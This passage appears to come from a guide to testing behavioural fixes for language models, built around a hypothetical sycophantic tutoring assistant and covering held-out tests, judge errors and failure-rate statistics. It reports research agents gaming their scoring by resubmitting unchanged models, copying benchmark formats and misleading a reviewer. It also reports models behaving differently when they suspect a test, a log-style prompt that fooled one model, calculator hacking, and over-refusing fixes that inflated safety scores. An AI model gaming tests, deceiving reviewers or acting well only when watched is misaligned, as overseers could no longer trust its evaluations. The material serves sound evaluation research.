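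Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in how scores on different test datasets were correlated. After training on the MNLI dataset, the partial correlation between scores on SciTail, which comes from science exams, and RTE, a more general dataset, was 0.61 in the largest OLMo2 model and −0.93 in the smallest. Whether correlations were positive or negative also varied with the training dataset, and larger models didn't have stronger correlations. Accuracy could also differ greatly between datasets. The largest OPT model, trained on the SNLI dataset, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of deliberately misleading paraphrases, where guessing would give 50%.

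Individual correlations may be unreliable, because some of the models scored close to chance on some datasets, where small changes in accuracy may be mostly noise, and because the results depend on how well the curves fit. The study covers one task and models of up to about 30 billion parameters. SmolLM, a newer model, had higher average correlations than an OPT model of similar size, so transfer may be becoming more predictable. The experiments also compared stages of training rather than finished fixes to a model's behaviour. Even so, they give developers no reason to assume a fix that transfers from arithmetic to history will also transfer to the gradebook.

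The BeLUGA results are compatible with this. Scores fell with distance on average, but individual functionalities sometimes didn't follow this pattern. The order of the steps can help developers plan tests and locate a failure, but they still need to test the nearer steps even if a fix has passed a distant one.

### Choosing the steps for a fix

Because one test can't replace another, the developers should choose tests that match how people will use the system next, such as tests on public roads for a driving program already tested in simulation. If schools plan to connect the tutoring assistant to their gradebooks next term, the developers should test tool use first. They can put off testing much larger models until someone plans to use one.

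What to test also depends on the kind of fix. An output filter that reads only the assistant's replies will miss a bad gradebook entry made with a tool, so its developers should test tool use early. Developers who rewrite a system prompt should test it in long conversations and again with each new model. For fine-tuning, it makes sense to start with new topics and formats, then retest after every later round of training. A new format may contain a cue from the training data, like the Python template that brought back harmful answers in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

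The developers should keep at least one transfer test unused until they have chosen the final version. For example, they could use history and chemistry to choose between versions, and save geography and the gradebook for testing the final version.

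## Checking the tests themselves

A bad fix can pass every test if the tests are faulty. Test cases may leak to the people or programs that build the fix. The tests may be too weak to reject a superficial fix, the judge may mislabel replies, and the model may behave well only because it recognises a test. The developers can check for each of these problems, usually with much less effort than it took to build the fix.

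### Keeping test cases hidden

If someone copies a few of the geography dialogues saved for the final test into the tutoring assistant's training data, that test no longer shows whether the fix transfers. The risk grows when AI agents build the fix, because they try hundreds of versions and nobody can read all their code.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) guarded against leaks with unusual care. They asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce ten faults in language models: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, using an open model with 2 to 7 billion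 parameters. Each version of a fix got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

The researchers gave different tests different jobs.

| Test | Job | What the agents learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five public benchmarks per fault | The agents optimise these | Scores, but no test cases |
| Three benchmarks of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions | Reject methods that damage general ability | Pass or fail |
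| One held-out benchmark per fault | Choose among the leading methods | Nothing |
| Audits with Petri | Final test | Nothing |

For each optimised benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

c = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has c = 0.5. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these values, (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n). Suppose one method has c values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three benchmarks, and another has 0.4 on all three. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 0.6 against 0.4. But its geometric mean is 0, so it ranks below the second method, which helped on every benchmark and has a geometric mean of 0.4.

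The agents submitted trained models and received only results, so they never saw a test case from the optimised benchmarks. The held-out cases belonged to a separate user account, and the operating system stopped the agents from reading them. Before training, each agent also had to describe its method, and a monitoring model checked the code for forbidden data and for differences from that description.

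For all ten faults, the method with the best score on the optimised benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out one. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading methods to study further. The benchmark could then no longer give an unbiased score for the chosen methods, so they relied on Petri, which they had not used to make the choice. In audits of one, three and five turns, the chosen methods reduced the fault in almost every comparison. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

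Some of these held-out tests were harder than others. For prompt injection, the agents optimised for benchmarks in which a model reads text, while the held-out benchmark tested a model that uses tools. For power seeking, the held-out benchmark used new games from a collection the agents had already optimised for. Success on the power-seeking test is therefore weaker evidence that a fix generalises.

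The agents' results depended heavily on which benchmarks they optimised. When a team optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark. The same method made the model worse on a second benchmark (−11.9%) and barely helped on a third (2.0%). Three more teams each optimised a different jailbreak benchmark and improved on it, but the average change on the three they hadn't optimised was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

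The agents sometimes tried to cheat. A monitor read the record of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and flagged 39 (2.4%), which Chen and colleagues excluded. Some attempts involved more than one type of cheating.

| Type of cheating | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Building training data that copied a benchmark's format | 10 |
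| Misleading the reviewer who approves proposals | 8 |

Only one flagged attempt reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The true number of attempts may be higher, since Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed each suspected case and the agents were the same model. The researchers also say these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### How a held-out test wears out

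The agents who resubmitted unchanged models had found a weakness in the scoring. One of them reasoned that scoring was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Developers can benefit from the same luck without meaning to, because each version they try on a held-out test gives them another chance at a high score.

Suppose the tutoring assistant's developers try 20 versions of the fix on 100 hidden dialogues, and every version has a true success rate of 90% on such dialogues. Each version has about a 6% chance of getting 95 or more right. If the results vary independently, the chance that at least one of the 20 versions reaches 95 is 1 − 0.942²⁰, or about 70%. The developers would probably choose that version and report its score of 95% or more, although it is no better than the others. Versions of one fix tend to fail on the same dialogues, which makes this overestimate smaller, but it rarely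 disappears.

The problem gets worse if the developers revise the fix after each result. They keep the changes that raise the score, and some of those help only with these 100 dialogues. This can happen even if nobody sees the dialogues, because the developers learn something about the test from each score.

Chen and colleagues point out a bias of this kind in their own results. They paid 28 experienced researchers to propose training methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. But the agents' result is the highest of about 150 noisy scores, and the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The comparison shows that the agents can find many useful methods, but it does not show that their ideas are better than the researchers'.

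Chen and colleagues' audits also suggest that higher scores on the optimised benchmarks eventually stop indicating much better behaviour. For two faults, they audited methods from different places in the ranking, scoring each conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the ranking 2.5 and the winner 2.1. For deception, the middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. A method near the bottom of the deception ranking had slightly improved the benchmark scores, but it scored 8.1 in the audit, worse than the untrained model's 7.5. With only four methods for each fault, they can't tell whether the benefit stops or just grows slowly.

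In another of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the agent directly optimised the score on Petri, the final test. After about 60 hours the model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but an independent check would need different tests, because the agent had been trying to improve this score.

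The tutoring assistant's developers should log every time they use the held-out dialogues. They can ask the tester to report only whether a version passed, without the score or the failing cases, so that they fit the assistant to those dialogues more slowly. After choosing the final version, they should run it once on fresh dialogues. If it gets 95% on the old set and 90% on the new one, and teachers agree that the sets are equally hard, the gap roughly measures how much reuse inflated the old score.

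### Running deliberately bad fixes

A well-hidden test may still be too easy. Programmers check for this with mutation testing, in which a tool makes a small change to a working program, such as replacing "and" with "or", and reruns the tests. If at least one test fails, the tests have detected the change.

Suppose a program unlocks a door only if a visitor has a card and knows the code. After a tool changes "and" to "or", a visitor with both still gets in and a visitor with neither still doesn't, so tests of these two cases pass. The suite needs a visitor who has only a card or only the code. The result is a simple fraction:

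mutation score = altered programs that the tests detect / altered programs that the tester runs

Some changes don't affect what a program does. No test can detect those, so the programmer has to leave them out of the count.

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward published the mutation testing method in 1978, and researchers later adapted it to neural networks. DeepMutation (2018) alters the training data, the training program or the trained network. DeepCrime (2021) bases its alterations on real developer mistakes. Both tools measure how well a set of tests detects faulty networks.

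A tester can check the tests for a behavioural fix in the same way, by building fixes known to be superficial and counting how many the tests reject. For the tutoring assistant, the tester might start with six such fixes. One memorises the correct reply to each reported dialogue. Another filters the output, replacing any reply that contains "you're right" with the assistant's previous answer. The table shows which of the six would pass the tests as the tester adds more kinds of dialogue, from left to right.

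| Deliberately bad fix | Reported dialogues | Plus new disputes | Plus protected exceptions | Plus repeated objections and follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise the reported dialogues | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Block "you're right" | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Always hold firm | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Hold firm against the first objection only | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
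| Defend 180, then calculate from 170 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Hold firm unless a worksheet header is present | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Bad fixes rejected | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The filter fails on new disputes because the assistant can still give way using different words, such as "Good catch, it's 170." The last fix passes every test in the suite, so the tester should add dialogues with a worksheet header and test it again. Most of these bad fixes take minutes to build. Adding "Never change an answer" to the system prompt produces an assistant that always holds firm, and a short program can store the memorised replies.

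A suite that rejected everything would also reject all six bad fixes, so the tester needs a good fix for comparison. If none exists yet, a teacher can write the assistant's replies in a sample of dialogues, and the suite should accept them. The tester should also read some replies from each bad fix to confirm that it misbehaves. People tend to invent bad fixes that their own tests would catch, so someone who didn't write the tests should contribute a few.

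AST, the steering method that scored well on correction in PatchBench but refused many harmless requests, is a bad fix of this sort that researchers proposed in earnest. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues produced many more. In the study's experiments with single jailbreak benchmarks, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests scored higher than methods that didn't, whichever benchmark was used. They achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement on HarmBench, compared with 28.6% for the other methods, and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 43.1%.

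Chen and colleagues had expected this and required every method to pass a separate check for over-refusal. They added the same check to a larger experiment, in which 12 agents spent a week reducing ten faults at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0 but failed the check. The best one that passed got 21.6. Of the 73 submissions that the checks rejected, 69 refused too much. Another check looked for incoherent text, because babble contains nothing harmful and a model that produces it therefore appears safe to a judge.

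Deliberately bad fixes can also show how large a fault must be before a test detects it. In the main study, the check on general ability rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for its score (the range of values consistent with the sample) fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per benchmark, that requires a drop of about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods scored lower on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points, and all ten passed. The researchers acknowledge that the check only rules out a collapse. A tester can find out in advance which losses a check would miss by running it on copies of the model with known losses of, say, 5, 10 and 15 points.

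### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even good tests give misleading results if the judge mislabels the replies. PatchBench uses WildGuard as its judge. To check it, Canesse and colleagues had three people label 202 replies from different models, steering methods and types of prompt, and compared WildGuard's labels with the majority view.

| | WildGuard: refusal | WildGuard: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
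| People: refusal | 67 | 11 |
| People: not a refusal | 4 | 120 |

Two numbers describe the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it recognises, and specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly labels as not refusals:

sensitivity = 67 / (67 + 11) = 0.859

specificity = 120 / (120 + 4) = 0.968

The refusal rate that the judge reports includes the real refusals it recognises and the other replies it wrongly counts:

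observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If WildGuard classifies 80% of a fixed model's responses to harmful prompts as refusals, the corrected refusal rate is (0.80 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.859 + 0.968 − 1), or about 93%. WildGuard's errors therefore make the measured rate about 13 points too low. If the required refusal rate were 90%, the fix would pass only after this correction.

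By the formula, WildGuard's bias depends on how often a model refuses, whereas Canesse and colleagues argue that WildGuard slightly undercounts refusals and that the bias is the same for every method. At a true refusal rate of 95%, the measured rate would be about 82%. At a true rate of 10%, it would be between 11% and 12%, because there are many more non-refusals to mislabel. The two kinds of mistake cancel at a true rate of about 19%. The judge also shrinks the differences between methods, so a true gap of 10 points appears as about 8. The order of the methods stays the same if the judge is equally accurate on all of them.

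The judge's sensitivity probably isn't the same on the scored replies as on the checked sample. With a sensitivity of 0.859, the judge would report an average of only 85.9% even if every reply were a refusal, but AST scored 95.6% on Qwen 3B. The correction would turn that into 112%, which is impossible, so WildGuard must have recognised a larger share of refusals in those replies than in the checked sample. The sample also has only 78 real refusals, so the estimate of 93% could easily be off by several points. A tester who wants to correct a score should measure the judge's accuracy on replies from the same model, with the same fix and the same type of prompt.

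This matters most when a fix changes how the system writes. Suppose the unfixed tutoring assistant gives up a correct answer in 40% of disputes, usually with a blunt "You're right, it's 170", and the judge detects 95% of these failures. After a fix, the assistant instead writes "I can see how you got 170, so let's go with that", and the judge detects only 60%. Even if the judge has no false positives, the reported failure rate drops from 38% to 24%, although the assistant gives way just as often. Teachers should therefore label samples of replies from before and after the fix, without knowing which are which.

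The judges that grade a model's outputs will make mistakes too. For PatchBench, Canesse and colleagues checked how well their judge, WildGuard, agreed with the majority view of a group of people. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. WildGuard's kappa with the majority was 0.84, and the kappas between pairs of people ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. WildGuard therefore agreed with the majority about as well as some of the people agreed with each other.

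### Scoring by keyword

A program that looks for particular words takes the least compute of any judge, but it can be much less accurate than WildGuard. Santillana (2026), in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, compared two small Spanish-language models for cybersecurity work, with about 0.66 and 1.1 billion parameters. Both are meant to call tools by writing a structured command that other software can run. They scored 0.660 and 0.650 on the project's usual test, but the scoring program could give credit for the right tool's name anywhere in the reply, even in ordinary prose.

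A stricter check gave a very different result. Santillana gave each model requests from its own training data and counted only complete, correctly formatted commands. The smaller model succeeded on all six requests, usually with a sensible command that differed from the one in the training data. The larger model failed every request in every run, with four to six requests per run. The looser check had given it credit for writing about tools. Where a command should start, it gave the opening marker a probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, so it wasn't close to calling a tool.

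Santillana then fine-tuned the larger model on a more varied set of conversations. On 269 requests from the training data, the share of correctly formatted commands rose from 10.0% to 95.9%. Much of this was memorisation, so he also wrote 238 prompts about names and addresses that the model hadn't seen, and it passed 53.6% of them. Like the smaller model, it called tools too readily. When a prompt mentioned a security flaw or a shell command but required no tool, it answered without one only 17% of the time. The keyword test would have given little sign of either this fault or the original one.

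A scoring program can also miss correct behaviour completely. An earlier attempt to repair the larger model had scored 0 out of 8, and Santillana later found two mistakes in the test. The test left out the instructions that had always come before requests in training. It also deleted the special markers around a command before scoring the reply, so even a perfect command would have counted as missing. In the terms used for WildGuard, this judge had a sensitivity of zero, so no formula can recover the true rate from its results.

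These experiments involve one researcher and two small models, but the check they suggest works for any judge. Before the tutoring assistant's developers score a fix, they can give the judge ten replies that clearly hold firm and ten that clearly give way, in varied wording. If the judge gets several wrong, they should repair it first.

### Tests that the model recognises

Correct labels describe how a model behaved in the test, but it may behave differently elsewhere. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of a fix for covert actions such as secretly withholding information relevant to a task. The researchers trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider written principles against such behaviour before acting. In a large set of tests unlike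 the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and did so more often after the training. This increase could also explain the fall. Suppose a model acts covertly in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 15% when it doesn't.

| | Share of runs in which it suspects a test | Overall rate of covert actions |
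|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 15% = 12.4% |
| After training | 90% | 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 15% = 3.3% |

The overall rate falls by almost three-quarters only because the model suspects a test more often. It is no more honest in either situation, and in real use, where it might rarely suspect a test, its behaviour could be almost unchanged.

Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't may not rule this out, because the model may mention a test more often in scenarios that are artificial for other reasons, and those scenarios may also offer less temptation. OpenAI and Apollo Research therefore changed the models' written reasoning to add or remove the belief that the situation was a test, then let the models continue. Adding the belief made covert actions less common, and removing it made them more common. The researchers concluded that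 awareness of the tests might explain part of the improvement, but they couldn't say how much.

It's hard to remove a model's awareness of tests and be sure that it has gone. To practise this, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests. When its system prompt mentions a fictional evaluator called Wood Labs, the model adds type hints (notes about what kind of data a function uses) to its Python code. They also trained it to keep adding them even if the user claims that the model is in real use, since a capable model presumably wouldn't believe such a claim.

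*Some short prompts can still trick an eval-aware model organism* reports that this second part of the training under-generalised. The model used type hints in 82% of the possible places with the cue and 26% without it. Conversational claims such as "You're deployed now" didn't fool it, but when the user's message included "INFO: Not evaluation", which looks like a line from a computer log, the rate with the cue fell to 29%. Hua repeated the experiment and got a similar result. The model is therefore a less demanding test for methods that suppress awareness, because a method might succeed on it and fail on a model that isn't so easily fooled.

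Testers can also reject fixes that make a model more suspicious that it is being tested. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues had a judge score how clearly each model showed that it recognised the audit, from 1 (no sign) to 10 (saying so unprompted and explaining how it knew). They rejected any training method that raised the score above the original model's. This check would catch the change in the invented example if the model stated its suspicions, but a model that recognised the audit without mentioning it would still pass.

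A tutoring assistant can behave differently in tests even if it has no hidden aim. If the developers wrote all the training and test dialogues in neat sentences, the fix might work only for students who write neatly. The developers can check how recognisable the tests are by mixing 50 test dialogues with 50 from real lessons and asking a teacher and, separately, a language model to sort them. If either sorter gets about 50 of the 100 right, the test dialogues are hard to tell from the real ones. If either gets 90 right, the developers should ask which details made the tests recognisable.

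The developers can then change those details while keeping the dispute the same, for example by adding spelling mistakes, an earlier question about homework and the school's usual system prompt. If the assistant gives up its correct answer in 1% of the neat dialogues and 12% of the realistic ones, the neat tests made the fix look more effective than it is. Adding the realistic dialogues to the training data may not solve the problem, because the assistant might learn to hold firm in only one more recognisable kind of dialogue. The developers should therefore keep some dialogues from other schools for a later test.

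## Counting failures and judging the difference

Suppose the tests and the judge have passed these checks, and the fixed tutoring assistant gives up a correct answer in 24 of 800 test dialogues, or 3%. (All numbers for the assistant here are hypothetical.) The acceptance rule allows at most 2%. Before the developers reject the fix, they need to know how far the true failure rate could be from 3%. That depends on how much independent evidence the 800 dialogues contain.

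### Variants of the same dialogue

For an observed rate p in n independent cases, the Wilson interval gives the range of true rates consistent with the result:

limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The formula moves the observed rate slightly towards 50%, then adds and subtracts a margin that shrinks as n grows. With 24 failures in 800 cases, the interval runs from 2.02% to 4.43%. The lower end is just above the 2% limit, so the developers would conclude that the fix isn't good enough.

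But the 800 dialogues aren't independent. The developers started with 40 reported failures and wrote 20 variants of each. If the assistant abandons the date of Magna Carta in one wording, it will probably abandon it in others. Suppose one reported failure accounts for 10 of the 24 failing variants, another for 8, and six others for one each, while the remaining 32 have none. The design effect measures how much this grouping reduces the evidence:

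design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample = number of cases / design effect

Here m is the number of variants per group and ρ is the within-group correlation, which is 0 when variants of one dialogue are no more alike than variants of different dialogues, and 1 when all 20 variants of a dialogue pass or fail together. For these counts ρ is about 0.3, so the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 and the effective sample size is about 119. The interval widens to between 1.1% and 7.8%, which includes 2%, so the developers can't tell whether the fix meets the limit.

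Writing more variants of each reported failure would hardly help. Even with 100 variants of each, the effective sample would be only about 130. With 200 reported failures and four variants of each, the developers would again have 800 dialogues, but the effective sample would be about 420.

The developers can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole groups. A program draws 40 reported failures at random from the 40, allowing repeats, and calculates the failure rate across all their variants. It does this 10,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. For these counts, the range is roughly 0.5% to 6.5%. This differs a little from the corrected Wilson interval because two reported failures account for 18 of the 24 failing variants. Neither method is very accurate when two groups contain most of the failures. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift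 in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does this for any grouped test.

The correction can be large in real tests. Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. A standard error measures how much a score would vary from one sample to another. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he grouped them by passage. On MGSM, which asks each mathematics question in several languages, grouping the versions of each question raised it from 0.86 to 1.62.

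Repeated runs of one dialogue also form a group. They reduce the noise from randomness in the replies, but not the noise from the choice of dialogues. Miller gives an example where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

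Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, just to get steadier scores. If the assistant gives way in 30% of runs of a dialogue, it might hold firm every time at temperature zero, and the developers would record none of the many failures that students would see.

### Comparing the same cases before and after

The developers also test 200 protected exceptions. The assistant handled 190 correctly before the fix and 170 after it. Because they used the same dialogues both times, they can see whether the result for each one changed.

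| | Right after the fix | Wrong after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the fix | 164 | 26 |
| Wrong before the fix | 6 | 4 |

McNemar's exact test uses only the 32 dialogues whose result changed. If the fix had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 26 to 6:

p = 2 × P(6 or fewer heads in 32 tosses) ≈ 0.0005

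The factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. A fix with no overall effect would produce a result like this about five times in 10,000, so the fix has almost certainly made the assistant worse on these exceptions.

The two totals alone give less information. A drop from 190 to 170 could mean 20 losses and no gains, for which p is about 0.000002, or 30 losses and 10 gains, for which p is about 0.002. The totals also don't show which dialogues to read. If 20 of the 26 losses involve equivalent answers such as 0.5 and ½, the developers have a narrow problem to solve. The total can also stay the same despite damage, since a fix that breaks eight exceptions and repairs eight others still scores 190.

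Comparing case by case usually makes the estimated difference more precise as well, because a hard dialogue tends to be hard both times. In an example by Miller, two models' scores on individual questions are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, so pairing them halves the variance of the difference. (The paper gives the reduction as a third, but its own formula gives a half.)

Some results would change even without a fix, because the replies are partly random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The tutoring assistant's developers can run the unfixed assistant twice on the 200 exceptions and count the changes. McNemar's test allows for this randomness, because random changes go in both directions equally often, but the developers should rerun an individual dialogue before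 attributing its changed result to the fix.

The test assumes that the dialogues are independent. If the 200 exceptions are 50 originals with four variants each, the developers should resample by original here too. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's methods to comparisons of more than two versions on the same grouped questions.

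A large p-value doesn't show that a fix is harmless. Suppose another fix breaks seven exceptions and repairs three. McNemar's test gives p = 0.34, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 5. If the acceptance rule allows a loss of at most 3 points, these 200 dialogues are too few to show that the fix meets it.

### When no test case fails

Suppose the developers now draw 300 disputes at random from real lessons, each from a different student, and a later version of the fix holds firm in all of them. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the upper limit, the developers look for the rate at which a clean run of n cases would have only a 5% chance:

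(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the 3/n limit the rule of three. The limit is about 1% for 300 clean cases, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 clean cases. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and it is higher still if the judge misses some failures.

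Grouped cases are a particular problem when nothing fails, because the developers can't estimate the within-group correlation. If all 800 variants had passed, the rule of three would give a limit of about 0.4%, but it treats the variants as independent. The cautious choice is to count only the 40 original dialogues, which gives a limit of 7.5%.

The limit also applies only to the kind of use the developers sampled. Suppose the assistant gives way in 70% of disputes in which a student says she will fail the course, and almost never otherwise. In an ordinary week, one dispute in 1,000 contains such a plea, so the failure rate is about 0.07% and a sample of 300 has about an 81% chance of containing no failures. In the week before final exams, one dispute in 20 contains the plea, so the failure rate is 3.5%, which is above the 1% limit that held in the ordinary week.

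OpenAI has tried to estimate real failure rates before a model's release by replaying its users' recent conversations and letting the new model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared such predictions with the rates after release. They also searched about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 in real use for new types of misalignment and found none. From this they calculated an upper limit of 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would give a lower limit, about 1 in 230,000, but they assumed that their audit would notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types.

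That limit depends on the audit being as sensitive as they assumed. Their evidence is that the audit would have found calculator hacking, the one new misalignment they know of in the models they studied. In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. They call this evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

The same behaviour produced the largest error in OpenAI's predictions for GPT-5.4. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) attributes most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, rather than to changes in what users asked. The predicted rate can therefore be wrong even when the sample contains the right questions. The paper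 reports that most errors were much smaller, with a median factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 models studied. It also says that the method, as tested, can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Training runs and the best of several fixes

Fine-tuning is partly random because the order of the training examples usually changes from run to run, so the same method and data can produce models that behave differently. For example, one inoculation prompt that Dubiński and colleagues tried suppressed the Hitler answers in only seven of ten trained models.

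Suppose the tutoring assistant's developers repeat their fine-tuning five times, and the five models fail in 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 7% of disputes. If they plan to release the first model, they need to test that model, and the other four don't change its failure rate. But if they claim that the method works, or intend to repeat it on next year's model, their sample size is the five training runs, even if testing each model on 800 dialogues gives 4,000 results. The average failure rate is 3%, and the 95% interval for the method's average, calculated from the spread of the five results, runs from about 0.1% to 5.9%. A rival method that failed in 4% of disputes in a single run could easily be just as good.

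Choosing the best of several candidates also makes the winner look better than it is, as in the earlier example of 20 versions tested on the same hidden dialogues. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of five will look too good by about 1.2 standard errors on average, and the best of 20 by about 1.9. In the example with 40 reported failures, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points after allowing for the groups. If five such candidates all truly fail in 3% of disputes, the winner's measured failure rate would average about 1.2%, and it would appear to meet the 2% limit.

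A correction for multiple comparisons reduces the risk of declaring a worthless fix effective. Suppose the developers compare five candidates with the unfixed assistant and get p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6. Three are below the usual threshold of 0.05. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first that isn't small enough. The first two pass because 0.004 is below 0.01 and 0.012 is below 0.0125, but the third fails because 0.03 is above 0.0167. The evalci library applies this correction to every comparison it runs, including any that the developers don't report. The developers still need fresh dialogues to remove the bias in the winner's score, which the correction doesn't address.

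### Estimating very rare failures

Waiting for rare failures to appear soon becomes impractical. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, developed a faster way to estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt. They alter the model so that it fails more often, sample replies from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. Statisticians call this importance sampling:

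estimated failure rate = (sum of w(x) over the sampled replies x that are failures) / number of sampled replies

w(x) = P(x | original model) / P(x | altered model)

Suppose the assistant has only two ways of giving up 180. It writes "You're right, it's 170" with probability 0.00008 and "Good catch, 170" with probability 0.00002, so its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. In 500 ordinary samples, the developers would have about a 95% chance of seeing neither. An altered version writes each reply with probability 0.1. In 500 samples from it, they would expect about 50 of each. The first reply has a weight of 0.0008 and the second a weight of 0.0002. With those counts, the estimate is (50 × 0.0008 + 50 × 0.0002) / 500, or 1 in 10,000, the correct rate.

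Angell and colleagues alter the model by steering it. A strongly steered model fails more often, but its replies may be so unlike the original's that a few replies with very large weights dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore blend the steered model's predictions with the original's, or use the steered model for only the first few tokens. They use a subset of the prompts to choose how strongly to steer and how much to blend.

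Angell and colleagues tested their method on five open models with 313 harmful requests that used no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it was randomly sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%. Estimates from 1,000 altered samples generally agreed with those from the 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that it can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

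They also estimated sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with 20 leading questions, such as whether the model agreed that nine-to-five schedules are outdated. The method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest when failures were rarest.

This agreement supports the method only for rates that 10,000 ordinary samples can measure. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful reply. Even ten harmful replies in 10,000 are consistent with true rates from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues' estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one request is therefore an extrapolation that ordinary sampling could not check.

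The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and the altered model must be able to produce any reply that the original could. The judge has to be extremely accurate too. If the model's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a judge that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 acceptable replies would report about ten false failures for every real one. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering, though they explain how to extend the method to reasoning and longer conversations.

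A precise estimate of the failure rate for one wording may be a poor guide to the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful replies rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewrite. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates could exaggerate such differences, but direct sampling confirmed the pattern. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply in 100 samples to 11% of the original requests and 61% of their worst rewrites.

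They then used estimates for some of the rewritten requests to predict the worst failure rate among the others:

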